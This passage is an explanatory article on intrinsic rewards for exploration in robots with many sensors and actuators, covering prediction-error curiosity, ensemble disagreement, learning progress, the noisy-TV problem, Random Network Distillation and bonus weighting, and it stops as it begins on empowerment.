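# Intrinsic motivation and curiosity-driven exploration in robots with many sensors and actuators

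## What intrinsic motivation is and why complex robots need it

In robotics and machine learning, intrinsic motivation is a way of getting an agent to explore by letting it generate its own reward for learning something, reaching somewhere new, or gaining control over its surroundings. Psychologists introduced the term for what people and animals do for its own sake, such as play. Engineers adopted the idea because a robot that learns by trial and error has little to learn from until a trial earns a reward, and a robot with dozens of joints may go through an enormous number of trials without earning any. A reward computed from the robot's own experience gives it something to learn from in the meantime.

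### The reinforcement learning loop

Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. For example, in one task from *HumanoidBench* (Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a simulated full-size Unitree H1 humanoid with two dexterous hands must pull a door open and walk through it.

This body has 61 actuators (in effect, motors) and 75 degrees of freedom, the independent ways in which a body can move. There are more degrees of freedom than actuators because some movements have no motor of their own. For instance, six of the 75 describe the whole robot's position and orientation, which it can change only by pushing against something. (Muscle-driven bodies have more actuators than degrees of freedom.) The robot's proprioception, its sensing of its own body, consists of 151 numbers, 76 for positions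 and 75 for speeds. Two cameras in the head supply images. The 448 touch sensors spread over the whole body each report a force in three dimensions, which adds 1,344 numbers.

The *state* is the full condition of the robot and the world at one moment, including things the robot cannot sense directly, such as the stiffness of a hinge. The *observation* is the data from the robot's sensors. Xue, He and colleagues (2025) used this distinction in *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* to teach a real humanoid to open doors. They first trained a simulated teacher that received the exact position of the handle, then trained a second controller to do the task using only camera images and proprioception.

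An *action* here is a list of 61 target joint positions, which the robot sends to its motors 50 times a second. The *policy*, written π, is the rule that turns a state or observation into an action, or into a probability for each possible action. After every action the world moves to a new state and the agent receives a *reward*, a single number r. The agent tries to maximise its expected *return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less. Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard form:

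G_t = r_{t+1} + γ r_{t+2} + γ² r_{t+3} + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the only reward is a 1 for opening the door, ten seconds from now. That is 500 steps away, so at this moment it contributes 0.99⁴⁹⁹, or about 0.007, to the return.

The *value function* V^π(s) is the return the agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows policy π. A good estimate of it lets the agent learn before it finishes the task. If a hand on the handle usually leads to an open door, that state has a high value, and a movement that brings the hand there counts as progress. But the agent has to build the estimate from rewards it has received. A robot that has never opened the door has received none, so its experience supports only an estimate of zero for every state, including those where its hand is on the handle.

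### Extrinsic and intrinsic reward

An extrinsic reward is given for success at a task that someone outside the agent has set. For the door, an engineer might give a reward of 1 when the hinge passes a certain angle and 0 otherwise. An agent computes an intrinsic reward from its own experience, without reference to a task. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) defines this strictly, allowing the calculation to use only what the agent observes during its lifetime and no hidden property of the environment. Under this definition, an intrinsic reward could use the robot's error in predicting what its fingertips are about to feel, but not a hinge angle read directly from the simulator.

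This calculation happens inside the robot, but outside the component that learns from reward. In the textbook picture, a "critic" in the environment gives the agent its reward. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, warns against taking "environment" to mean only what is outside the robot's skin. The agent, in the technical sense, is just the learning component, so its environment includes the critic, memory and sensors inside the robot.

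So one turn of the loop runs as follows. The cameras, joints and touch sensors deliver an observation. A module inside the robot compares it with something the robot has stored, perhaps its past observations, perhaps the output of a forward model (a learned function that predicts the next state from the current state and action). From the comparison the module computes an intrinsic reward. If there is a task, the robot combines this with the extrinsic reward, usually as a weighted sum, which Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, write as

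r = α r_int + β r_ext.

The learning algorithm receives r and adjusts the policy, which then issues the next 61 commands. The algorithm needs no changes to handle the extra term. When β is zero, the robot is in a phase of reward-free exploration, meaning it receives no extrinsic reward.

The boundary between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards is less clear than in the formula. Barto points out that all of an animal's reward signals arise inside its body, even those that follow food or praise, so location cannot separate the two kinds. He instead proposes a continuum from rewards with a short, direct link to survival, such as eating, to those with a long, uncertain link, such as play. For robots, Aubret and colleagues offer a more usable test, that an extrinsic reward does not depend on the agent's previous experience. The engineer's reward for opening the door is the same the thousandth time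 as the first, whereas the robot's surprise wears off. This test fits surprise and novelty better than it fits control. Empowerment, a measure of how much influence an agent's actions can have, depends in Belikov's account on the state, the environment's dynamics and the available actions, which may stay the same however much the agent has practised. A safer criterion is therefore whether the reward refers to a task.

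### Why a sparse reward defeats random search

A sparse reward is an extrinsic reward that is zero except on success. In *DreamControl* (2025), a humanoid learning to open a door receives a sparse reward that is zero until the door has opened past a threshold, along with other rewards. With the sparse reward alone, the robot would have to reach its first success through random variation in its actions.

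A toy calculation shows how quickly that becomes hopeless. Suppose that opening the door only requires a pose in which each of the robot's d joints is in the right fifth of its range. If the robot picks every joint angle independently and at random, each pose has a 5^-d chance of success. The last column assumes the robot tries 50 new poses a second.

| Joints that must be right | Chance per random pose | Average wait |
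|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 25 | half a second |
| 7 | 1 in 78,125 | 26 minutes |
| 20 | about 1 in 10^14 | about 60,000 years |

Faster simulation helps only to a limited extent. Ten thousand simulated robots searching in parallel would cut the 60,000 years to six, about the same reduction as removing six joints from the problem.

This calculation leaves out some factors that make the task easier and others that make it harder. Many joints hardly matter for opening a door, and many different poses will work, so the number of joints that have to agree is smaller than the number the robot has. But opening a door takes a sequence of reaching, gripping, turning and pulling, and a two-legged robot that adopts random poses will probably fall before it gets to gripping. Real learning algorithms also make small changes to what the robot is already doing instead of drawing each pose afresh. The numbers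 are therefore not an estimate for any actual robot, but the exponential growth still applies, because each additional joint that must be right multiplies the wait.

Oudeyer (2018), in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, describes a humanoid robot in front of a joystick that steers a toy crane, which can push a ball that the robot can't reach. An engineer who wants the ball to move would reward the robot in proportion to the ball's speed. But a single arm movement takes several dozen numbers to specify, and the whole space of commands and perceptions has several hundred dimensions. Most random commands don't bring the hand into contact with the joystick, so the reward stays at zero and gives the algorithm nothing to learn from. Rayyes (2023), in *Intrinsic motivation learning for real robot applications*, concludes more generally that random exploration is unrealistic for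 robots with many degrees of freedom, and that systematic search works no better.

Designers often avoid sparse rewards by rewarding partial progress, for example every centimetre the robot's hand moves towards the handle, but this can mislead the robot. Oudeyer gives the example of an infant who wants a box of sweets on top of the kitchen furniture. A reward for getting closer would keep the child at the foot of the furniture with one arm stretched up, when the solution starts with going away to fetch a chair. Xue and colleagues ran into a related problem while training their teacher in simulation. When the robot grasped the door handle before it had learned to turn it, it incurred penalties for motor effort and contact force, so it unlearned the grasp.

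The researchers engineered around this problem by splitting the task into stages with separate rewards, starting many trials from saved snapshots of the later stages, and building on a controller that could already walk. The finished robot succeeded in 83% of real-world trials, compared with 80% for human experts operating the same robot by remote control. The final round of training worked with little more than a yes-or-no success signal because the robot was already succeeding sometimes. This fits the diagnosis that sparse reward is a problem mainly before the first success.

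A robot can therefore learn to open a door without intrinsic reward, and some of the most impressive humanoid results don't use it. But the engineered approach needs a person who already knows roughly how to do the task. *Into My Arms* (2026), in which a humanoid moves a medical mannequin from a bed to a wheelchair, still supplies a path for the object to follow, on the grounds that searching for the robot's and the object's movements together is too hard. Someone has to do that work again for each new task. The case for intrinsic reward is strongest when nobody can do it, or when the tasks are not known in advance.

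### What gets harder as the body grows

A more complex body makes exploration harder in three ways. First, it has more sensor channels. With well over a thousand touch readings, 151 joint readings and two video streams, almost every moment differs from every other in some respect, and the robot has to find out which differences are relevant to doors. Second, it has more actuators, which move in parallel and have to be right at the same time. The toy calculation captures this difficulty. Third, the robot has to choose what to practise. Even with perfect control of every joint, it could practise nothing but waving. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, note that the number of possible behaviours is potentially infinite and that order matters, since a robot should learn to grasp an object before it learns to put it in a box.

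Having many sensors and having many actuators are separate problems. A two-joint arm watched by a high-resolution camera has many sensor readings but few actuators, while a snake robot with many joints and no camera has many actuators but far fewer sensor readings. Experiments do not always separate the two problems. When Sferrazza and colleagues tested four leading algorithms of the time on their humanoid, the algorithms fell short of the success threshold on most tasks, even though nearly all the tasks gave intermediate rewards. They attributed this mainly to the size of the state and action spaces, and observed that the hands made it harder to learn even walking, which barely uses them. But the hands increase both the joint readings, from 51 to 151, and the actuators, from 19 to 61, so the result cannot show which increase made learning harder.

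### Families of intrinsic reward and their history

Intrinsic rewards fall into a few families. An agent receives surprise and uncertainty rewards when its predictions are wrong, uncertain, or improving. It receives novelty rewards for reaching states it has seldom or never visited, and control rewards for having a large and reliable influence on what happens next or for acquiring distinct skills. Researchers define these families differently, and Rayyes sees no clear border between surprise and novelty, since a large prediction error often indicates an unfamiliar situation.

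The idea of intrinsic motivation comes from psychology. Barto, following the psychologists Deci and Ryan, traces the term to a 1950 study in which Harry Harlow found that rhesus monkeys would work for hours at mechanical puzzles without food or any other reward. Such results were hard to explain under the dominant theory of the time, which held that all behaviour serves bodily needs such as hunger, directly or by learned association. So was the finding that rats would cross electrified grids to explore a new space. Robert White argued in 1959 for a basic need to deal effectively with one's surroundings. Daniel Berlyne emphasised novelty, surprise and complexity, and thought moderate amounts were the most attractive. Their two accounts already show the split between rewards for control and rewards for surprise or novelty.

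*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) presented an algorithm for curiosity, defined as the desire to improve a predictor of the environment's reactions. An earlier version rewarded prediction errors, which draws the agent to whatever is unpredictable in a partly random world. The 1991 system instead rewarded improvement in the reliability of its predictions. In a simulated world of 100 states, its model's error fell up to ten times faster than under random search.

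In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Singh, Barto and Chentanez placed a simulated agent in a playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, buttons for music and a toy monkey that cried out only after a sequence of 14 actions. The agent received a reward for each change in light or sound, in proportion to how badly it had predicted the change. It repeated an event until it could produce it reliably, then moved on as the reward shrank. It learned to control the lights early and reused that skill when learning to make the monkey cry out. The researchers had chosen in advance which events counted as interesting. They had also given the agent ready-made actions such as "move hand to eye", and it had no joints to coordinate.

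Developmental robotics models robot learning on infants and uses robots to test ideas about infants. Researchers in this field brought curiosity to physical robots, but progress was slow. Rayyes reported in 2023 that most intrinsic motivation methods had run only in simulation because they needed more practice than real hardware can withstand.

From about 2016, researchers used deep learning to apply the same ideas to much larger inputs. An agent in a world of 100 states can count its visits to each one, but a robot with cameras almost never receives the same image twice, so it needs a neural network to judge what is new. Houthooft and colleagues' VIME (2016) rewarded agents for gaining information about how the environment works. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues rewarded errors in predicting learned features of the next observation. Random network distillation, introduced in 2018, provided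 a novelty signal that needs no counting. A standard test for such methods was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game played with one joystick and one button, in which points come only after long runs of correct moves.

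## Rewards for surprise, uncertainty and novelty

A humanoid robot that has never opened a door can still make a prediction at every step, such as what its fingertips will feel when they touch the handle, and check it. Its prediction errors can serve as a reward long before it first succeeds. Its uncertainty about what will happen, the speed at which it is learning, and the unfamiliarity of the state it has reached can also serve as rewards. Each of these signals is calculated differently, and most become unreliable when part of the environment is random.

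### Forward-model error

The simplest reward for surprise comes from the errors of a forward model f, usually a neural network. The agent uses f to predict the result of taking action a_t in state s_t, then acts, observes the real next state s_{t+1}, and rewards itself with the squared distance between prediction and outcome:

r_t = ‖f(s_t, a_t) − s_{t+1}‖²

The agent then trains its model f on what happened. The first time the robot pushes the door, the model may predict that nothing will move, and the error is large. After enough pushes the model predicts the swing well, and pushing brings almost no reward, so the agent does better trying something else. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) starts from surprisal, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the outcome. When the model's predictions are Gaussian with fixed variance,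 surprisal reduces to the squared error, apart from constants.

Rewarding an agent for prediction error works badly on raw camera images. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. No model can predict where every leaf will be in the next image, so the error stays high and the agent keeps watching, even though the leaves don't affect it. Models that can represent only one peak of probability have a related weakness. When two outcomes are possible, Belikov explains, such a model predicts something in between. If a door sometimes swings and sometimes sticks, the model predicts a half-swing and is wrong in both cases.

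Burda and colleagues tested how well agents perform when forward-model error is their only reward. They used 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games, and removed the signal that marks the end of a game, because it can reveal that dying is bad. They measured the error on raw pixels and on three kinds of features (shorter numerical descriptions of the screen). Raw pixels did badly in every environment. Curious agents scored more points than random players in 70% of the Atari games with features from a fixed random network, and in 75% with the features described below. In *Breakout*, for example, knocking out bricks produces increasingly complicated patterns, and losing the last life brings back the familiar full wall, so an agent that seeks surprise also plays well. In *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, curious agents could do worse than random players. The researchers suggest that game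 designers place new things along the path to success, which would explain much of the good performance, but few of a robot's surroundings are arranged this way.

### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

Pathak and colleagues' remedy for the leaves was to measure the error in a description of the scene that omits them. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) has an encoder φ, which turns the images into 288 features, and two predictors. An inverse model g receives the features of two successive states and guesses which action came between them:

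â_t = g(φ(s_t), φ(s_{t+1}))

Training adjusts g and φ together to make this guess accurate. The position of a leaf gives no clue to the agent's action, so nothing in the training pushes φ to encode it. A forward model then predicts the next features from the current features and the action, and its error, scaled by a constant η, is the reward:

φ̂(s_{t+1}) = f(φ(s_t), a_t)

r_t = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_{t+1})‖²

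In a nine-room maze built from the game *Doom*, the agent received an extrinsic reward only for finding a vest. Starting 270 steps away, agents with the ICM learned to find it every time, while the same algorithm without curiosity never did. From 350 steps away, two thirds of the ICM runs reached a perfect score, but agents rewarded for pixel error failed in every run. When the researchers replaced 40% of the image with white noise in the 270-step version, the ICM agent still scored perfectly, but the pixel-error agent did much worse than without the noise.

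The same study shows that curiosity can fail when further progress requires a long, exact sequence of actions. In *Super Mario Bros.*, with no reward from the game, the agent crossed more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies. It then reached a pit that takes a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to jump. Because the agent had never crossed the pit, it had never been surprised by anything beyond it, so it had no signal to follow and could only search for the sequence at random. When the researchers moved the trained agent to the third level and let it continue on curiosity alone, it got stuck at a hard point. Everything before that point stopped surprising it, and it gradually unlearned what it could do. Its average distance fell from 319 to 98.

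The features may leave out things that matter but that the agent can't immediately affect. This could be a serious problem for a humanoid, because its joint angles before and after a step nearly determine the command it sent. The inverse model could predict the command from joint angles alone, so the encoder might never represent the door. The features also don't remove noise that the agent itself causes. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes how Burda and colleagues gave an agent a remote control for a television with unpredictable pictures. A change of picture then helps predict the action, so the features include it, and the agent can surprise itself by pressing the button.

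### Ensemble disagreement and information gain

To estimate its own uncertainty, an agent can train several forward models on the same data, each from a different random starting point, and measure the spread of their predictions:

r_t = Var_i[f_i(s_t, a_t)]

The models in an ensemble agree where they have had plenty of data and differ where they have had little. Their spread, called ensemble disagreement, estimates epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove. The remaining uncertainty is aleatoric, and comes from randomness in the world. For example, if the models predict throws of a fair coin, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, after thousands of throws they all predict 0.5 because that minimises their squared error. Each model is still wrong by 0.5 on every throw, but the spread among them is close to zero, so the agent gets almost no reward for watching more throws.

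The formula does not use the real next state, so the agent can compare actions before it takes any of them, but it has to train and run several networks. If the models share a mistake, their predictions agree, and the agent gets no reward for visiting the states that would reveal it.

Disagreement is closely related to information gain, which *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines as the reduction in uncertainty about a model's parameters that a new observation brings. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network. Sukhija, Coros and colleagues (2024), in *MaxInfoRL*, use an upper bound that needs only the disagreement and an estimate of the noise:

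I(s, a) ≤ Σ_j log(1 + σ_j²(s, a) / σ²)

Here σ_j² is the models' disagreement about the j-th number they predict, σ² is the variance of the noise, and the sum includes every number in the state plus the extrinsic reward. If σ² is 1, a disagreement of 1 contributes 0.69 and a disagreement of 100 contributes 4.6. The logarithm therefore keeps one very uncertain prediction from dominating the sum.

An agent rewarded for information about the state of the world can keep earning reward by throwing a fair die forever, because every throw yields ln 6, or about 1.8, nats of information about which face is up. A reward for information about the model's parameters fades once the agent has learned that the six faces are equally likely.

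Scoring each step separately also leads to double counting. Many agents now plan by imagining short sequences of steps inside their own forward model. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, point out that such an agent can collect full credit for visiting the same uncertain junction several times in one imagined sequence, although the later visits would teach it little. Their Conditional Information Gain reward subtracts the overlap:

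r_t = log(K_tt + σ²d − k_tᵀ K̃⁻¹ k_t)

K_tt is the disagreement at step t, and σ²d is the noise summed over the d numbers the models predict. The vector k_t measures how closely the pattern of disagreement at step t matches the pattern at each earlier step. The matrix K̃ holds the same comparisons among the earlier steps, with the noise term added on its diagonal. For example, suppose two steps each have a disagreement of 1.0 and the noise term is 0.1. If their patterns of disagreement are unrelated, the quantity inside the logarithm is 1.1 at both steps. If the patterns are identical, it drops to 0.19 at the second step.

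### Learning progress

Schmidhuber's 1991 system rewarded improvement in the agent's predictions. The simplest per-step version compares the error e on one transition before and after the model trains on it:

r_t = e(s_t, a_t; θ_t) − e(s_t, a_t; θ_{t+1})

where θ_t and θ_{t+1} are the model's parameters before and after the update. A transition that the model has mastered leaves no room for improvement, and pure noise should allow little. But one update changes the error only slightly, and an update on a random outcome also lowers the error on that particular outcome, even though the model is no better at predicting the next one. The signal is therefore weak and unreliable. Two recent methods each replace one of the terms with the output of a second network.

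Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, call their method Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM). Every so many steps the agent retrains its forward model. A separate error model m learns to predict how wrong the forward model was, on average, before the latest retraining. The reward is the difference between this expected old error and the actual new one, both on a logarithmic scale:

r_t = m(o_t, a_t) − log MSE_t

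where o_t is the current observation and MSE_t is the mean squared error of the new prediction. The researchers prove, under assumptions that include Gaussian noise, that this reward is zero exactly when the model has gained no information. They also show why the error model is needed. A comparison with a single old model, instead of an expected error, can come out negative when the agent has in fact learned something.

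Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, begin with a different aim, which is to reduce the model's error over everything the agent has visited so far. Computed directly, that would mean re-testing the whole history after every update. But when they add up the improvements over the whole of training, without discounting, the intermediate errors cancel. Each transition contributes its error now minus the error that will remain at the end. The agent can't know that final error, so a second network, the critic c, learns to estimate it:

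r_t = e(s_t, a_t; θ_t) − c(s_t, a_t)

The reward is the forward-model error when c is fixed at zero, and one-step learning progress when c equals the error just after the update. The critic trains on the same after-update errors, but averages them over many visits and similar states to smooth out chance variation. If its estimate for a noisy transition is too low, the reward stays high and the agent keeps returning, which provides the data needed to correct the estimate.

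### The noisy-TV problem

An agent rewarded for prediction error may watch television static indefinitely, because no model can predict it. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. Hou and colleagues distinguish noise that is present whatever the agent does from noise that the agent's own actions trigger. On a robot, the source of noise might be a flickering camera pixel or a loose touch sensor that gives random readings whenever the hand moves.

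Suppose a robot has three sensor channels. Its forward model already predicts the first perfectly. The second is learnable, and each round of practice removes a fifth of the remaining error, so the error falls from 1.0 to about 0.1 in ten rounds. The third is random, and its error stays at 1.0. The table gives the reward from each channel in the first round ("early") and in a round that begins with the learnable channel's error at 0.1 ("late"). The disagreement columns assume an ideal ensemble, whose members' predictions scatter evenly around the best possible prediction, so their spread equals the removable part of the error.

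| Channel | Prediction error, early | Prediction error, late | Disagreement, early | Disagreement, late | Learning progress, early | Learning progress, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learnable | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Random | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Prediction error gives the robot no reason early on to prefer the learnable channel to the random one, and later it rewards the random channel ten times as much, so it becomes more misleading as the robot learns. Disagreement and learning progress both favour the learnable channel throughout. A perfect Curiosity-Critic would match the disagreement columns while using one forward model instead of several. LPM would behave a little differently because it uses a logarithm. Reducing the error by one fifth earns a reward of log 1.25, or about 0.22, whether the error starts at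 1.0 or at 0.1, so the robot would keep exploring the learnable channel for longer.

Disagreement and learning progress rank the channels the same way here only because predictions of the learnable channel improve steadily. If a channel were learnable in principle but too hard for the robot's network, disagreement could stay high while learning progress stayed near zero.

The zeros in the bottom row are also idealised. Untrained models make different guesses about the random channel until they have enough data to settle on the same average. Estimates of learning progress have sampling error. If the random channel is Gaussian noise and the robot compares its average error over 100 readings before an update with its average error over 100 fresh readings afterwards, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.2 from chance alone, which is as large as the true early progress on the learnable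 channel. By the late stage, the robot would need 10,000 readings both before and after the update to reduce this variation to the size of the true progress.

### Visit counts, Random Network Distillation and state entropy

Novelty rewards don't require the agent to predict what its actions will do. The oldest kind counts visits. If N(s) is the number of times the agent has been in state s, the reward is typically

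r(s) = 1 / √N(s)

so the first visit earns 1, the hundredth 0.1 and the ten-thousandth 0.01. For camera images, which almost never repeat exactly, Bellemare and colleagues in 2016 replaced the count with a pseudo-count, which an agent can compute from a density model, a learned estimate of how probable each observation is. Suppose an image has appeared 3 times in 99, so that the model gives it a probability ρ of 3/99. After one more appearance the probability ρ′ is 4/100. The formula

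N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

then recovers the count of 3. The formula still works when the density model generalises between similar images, so an image that the agent has never seen can have a pseudo-count above zero because it resembles familiar ones. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* points to a link with uncertainty, since counts and pseudo-counts both amount to the information gained by an agent that is learning such a density model.

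Random Network Distillation (RND) avoids estimating probabilities. *HAC Explore* (2021) sets out the procedure. The agent starts with two networks that have random weights. It never trains the target network, which turns each state into an arbitrary but fixed list of numbers. It trains the predictor network to produce the same numbers for the states it has visited. The reward is the squared difference between the two outputs:

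r(s) = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

with f̂ the predictor and f the target. The predictor matches the target closely on states it has trained on often and badly on unfamiliar ones. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, used the method, together with a more flexible way of combining the two kinds of reward, to beat the average human score on *Montezuma's Revenge* without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. They believed this was the first such result.

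RND only partly solves the television problem. The predictor can learn the target's output for any given picture because that output never changes, but every frame of static is a new picture. The error can also differ between two equally unfamiliar states, because both networks start from random weights. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) addresses this inconsistency by drawing the target's output from a normal distribution, which makes it possible to analyse how the bonus shrinks. The analysis assumes that the distributions for different states are independent, which may not be true of similar states.

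The early successes of exploration bonuses were partly due to other parts of the agent. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) compared bonuses using the same strong learning algorithm for each. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, a pseudo-count bonus reached 5,000 points within 200 million frames and matched the newer bonuses, and every method did better than originally reported. The RND agent used only the bonus from Burda and colleagues' system, so the comparison does not show how the full system would have ranked.

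State entropy turns novelty into a goal for the agent's whole pattern of visits. The entropy of the states it visits is H = −Σ p(s) log p(s), which is highest when it spends equal time everywhere. An agent with continuous sensors can't list its states, but it can use the distance to its nearest neighbours among earlier states, since a state far from all the others lies in a thinly visited region. Active Pre-Training (APT), which Liu and Abbeel introduced in 2021, uses a reward of roughly this form:

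r(s) = log(1 + average distance from s to its k nearest neighbours)

A state whose neighbours are on average 0.1 away receives a reward of about 0.1, and one whose neighbours are 3 away receives about 1.4. The agent needs no forward model, but it needs features in which distance reflects how different two states are, and this is harder to achieve with many dimensions. Static also receives a high reward under this method, because two frames of it are always far apart.

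### How the rewards perform when the world is noisy

Bhaskara and Wang recreated the television problem in a grid of 30 by 30 cells. In one half, each cell always shows the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In the other half, every visit produces a new random pattern. The agent starts on the boundary, and its score is the forward model's error on the learnable half after 35,000 steps, averaged over five runs. Random wandering left an error of 2.35. Agents rewarded for forward-model error spent almost all their time among the random cells and finished at 7.11. RND reached 6.84 when it received the pixels but 2.22 when it received the agent's position, which contains no noise, so its success depended on its sensor input. The Curiosity-Critic agent did best, at 1.86, though a version given the true noise level reached 1.74.

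One-step learning progress finished at 2.94, worse than random movement, which supports the concern that its signal is weak and unreliable. The critic's estimate for the random cells came within 5% of the true noise level after only 400 steps. Random movement did well in this grid because nothing blocks the way into the learnable half. It would not have that advantage in a robot that has to balance before it can go anywhere. Bhaskara and Wang did not compare their method with ensembles and have tested it only on this grid.

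Hou and colleagues compared LPM with an ensemble and other rewards on a simulated car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill. In the noisy version, the agent has an extra control that freezes the car and replaces its observation with random numbers. The table shows how much of the space of positions and speeds the agents covered, averaged over five runs. The noise subtraction row is for the method proposed in *How to Stay Curious*, where the agent estimates the noise and subtracts it from the squared error.

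| Reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (LPM) | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random Network Distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Noise subtraction | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Error in inverse-dynamics features (as in the ICM) | 90.9% | 12.8% |

The inverse-dynamics features failed, as expected from the remote-control argument, because the agent could set off the noise itself. LPM lost the least coverage, but its lead over the ensemble in the runs with noise was smaller than the standard deviation across its own runs (14.6 points), and without noise the ensemble covered more. The ensemble lost a third of its coverage, which is more than the ideal case in the worked table would suggest, possibly because a random observation becomes the input for the next prediction, and the models' predictions tend to differ on inputs unlike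 their training data.

LPM also did well with larger inputs. In a three-room maze seen through a 160-by-120-pixel camera, it visited the most states under both kinds of noise, though a distance-based novelty method visited slightly more without noise. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, LPM reached non-trivial scores within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million.

Joseph and colleagues ran the broadest of these recent comparisons, testing seven rewards on twelve tasks with the same base algorithm. Half the tasks were grid puzzles with doors, keys and obstacles, and half were continuous control, such as walking a simulated four-legged robot through a maze. On the three noisy grid puzzles, RND, the ICM and APT fell to almost no successes. Plain disagreement and Conditional Information Gain kept working, with Conditional Information Gain doing better on all three. Both use the same ensemble, so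 the difference must come from how they turn disagreement into a reward. The gain over plain disagreement was also large in the walking task without noise, where successive steps tend to explore the same thing the agent doesn't yet know about its legs. When the researchers removed the correction for this overlap, the agent still learned, but more slowly.

Without noise, the best reward depended on the task. On one clean grid puzzle, APT had about twice as many successes as Conditional Information Gain because visiting everything evenly happened to suit the puzzle. In the clean walking maze, APT and RND never got beyond the starting region. The robot must coordinate eight joints before it can visit anywhere new, and a reward for distant states helps little with that. Conditional Information Gain had the best overall score, but all these results come from imagined sequences of about 15 steps,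 and the computation needed to calculate overlap grows with the cube of the sequence's length.

### Combining a bonus with a task reward

When an agent also has a task, the intrinsic part of its weighted sum of rewards acts as a bonus, and even a bonus that looks tiny can distract it from the task. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 for opening a door ten seconds from now is worth about 0.007 to the humanoid. A bonus of b per step that never ends is worth b/(1 − 0.99), or 100b. A random sensor channel that keeps yielding a weighted bonus of 0.0001 per step is therefore worth 0.01, and a robot that has to choose between the two earns more discounted reward by watching the channel. A much smaller weight may leave the bonus too weak to bring the robot to the door. The right weight also changes during training, because a good bonus shrinks as the agent learns.

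One common way to balance intrinsic and extrinsic rewards is to explore first and work on the task later. Sukhija and colleagues tested a version in which the agent follows only the intrinsic reward for the first quarter of its experience and only the extrinsic reward after that. Someone has to choose the switching point for each task, and the agent stops seeking information after the switch. Chen and colleagues (2022) instead adjust the weight on the intrinsic reward automatically, so that a policy trained on both rewards does at least as well on the task as one trained on the task alone. This can make the intrinsic reward fade too early. Sukhija and colleagues tried the method in simulations of a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a two-legged walker, and penalized the agent for large movements. With such a penalty, agents can easily settle for doing nothing, which is a poor solution. The method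 quickly cut the weight to zero, and the agents explored too little to find anything better.

MaxInfoRL builds on Boltzmann exploration, a standard method in which the agent chooses actions at random but favours those with a higher estimated return Q. Sukhija and colleagues add the information gain I to the exponent:

π(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)/α + I(s, a))

The temperature α controls how much the agent explores. At a low temperature, the agent mostly chooses the actions with the highest Q. At a high temperature, Boltzmann exploration chooses actions almost uniformly, whereas MaxInfoRL still favours informative ones. For example, if two actions have the same Q but the models' disagreement about the outcome is 1.0 for one and 0.1 for the other, and the models predict a single number with a noise variance of 1, MaxInfoRL chooses the more informative action about 65% of the time, compared with 50%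 for Boltzmann exploration.

In practice the algorithm gives randomness and information separate temperatures. It chooses the policy that maximises the expected value of

Q(s, a) − α₁ log π(a | s) + α₂ I(s, a)

and adjusts α₂ by comparing the current policy with a slowly updated copy of itself. If the current policy's actions are expected to yield less information than the copy's, α₂ rises, and if they yield more, it falls. The bonus therefore follows what the agent can still learn, without a schedule that someone has to set in advance. In the tests with movement charges, α₂ did not collapse to zero, and MaxInfoRL performed best.

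Sukhija and colleagues also tested MaxInfoRL on *HumanoidBench*, using the H1 robot without hands. It did better at walking and running than the same base algorithm without the information bonus, but was slightly slower to learn to stand, which needs little exploration. On a different simulated humanoid controlled from camera images, it reached the highest returns the researchers knew of for an algorithm that doesn't plan with a model. MaxInfoRL needs an ensemble of forward models, which the agent uses only to compute the bonus. The results show that an information bonus can speed up learning on a body with many joints. Because these humanoid tasks reward partial progress, they don't test whether the bonus can lead such a body to its first success under a sparse reward.

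## Rewards for influence and for distinct skills

A humanoid rewarded for surprise or novelty may learn a lot about a door without being able to open it at will. Rewards for control target that ability directly. Empowerment measures how many different outcomes a robot could bring about from its current state, and skill discovery trains a set of behaviours that each have a different effect. Both are based on mutual information, a quantity from information theory.

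### Mutual information and empowerment

The mutual information between two variables is the average amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, give the standard definition:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

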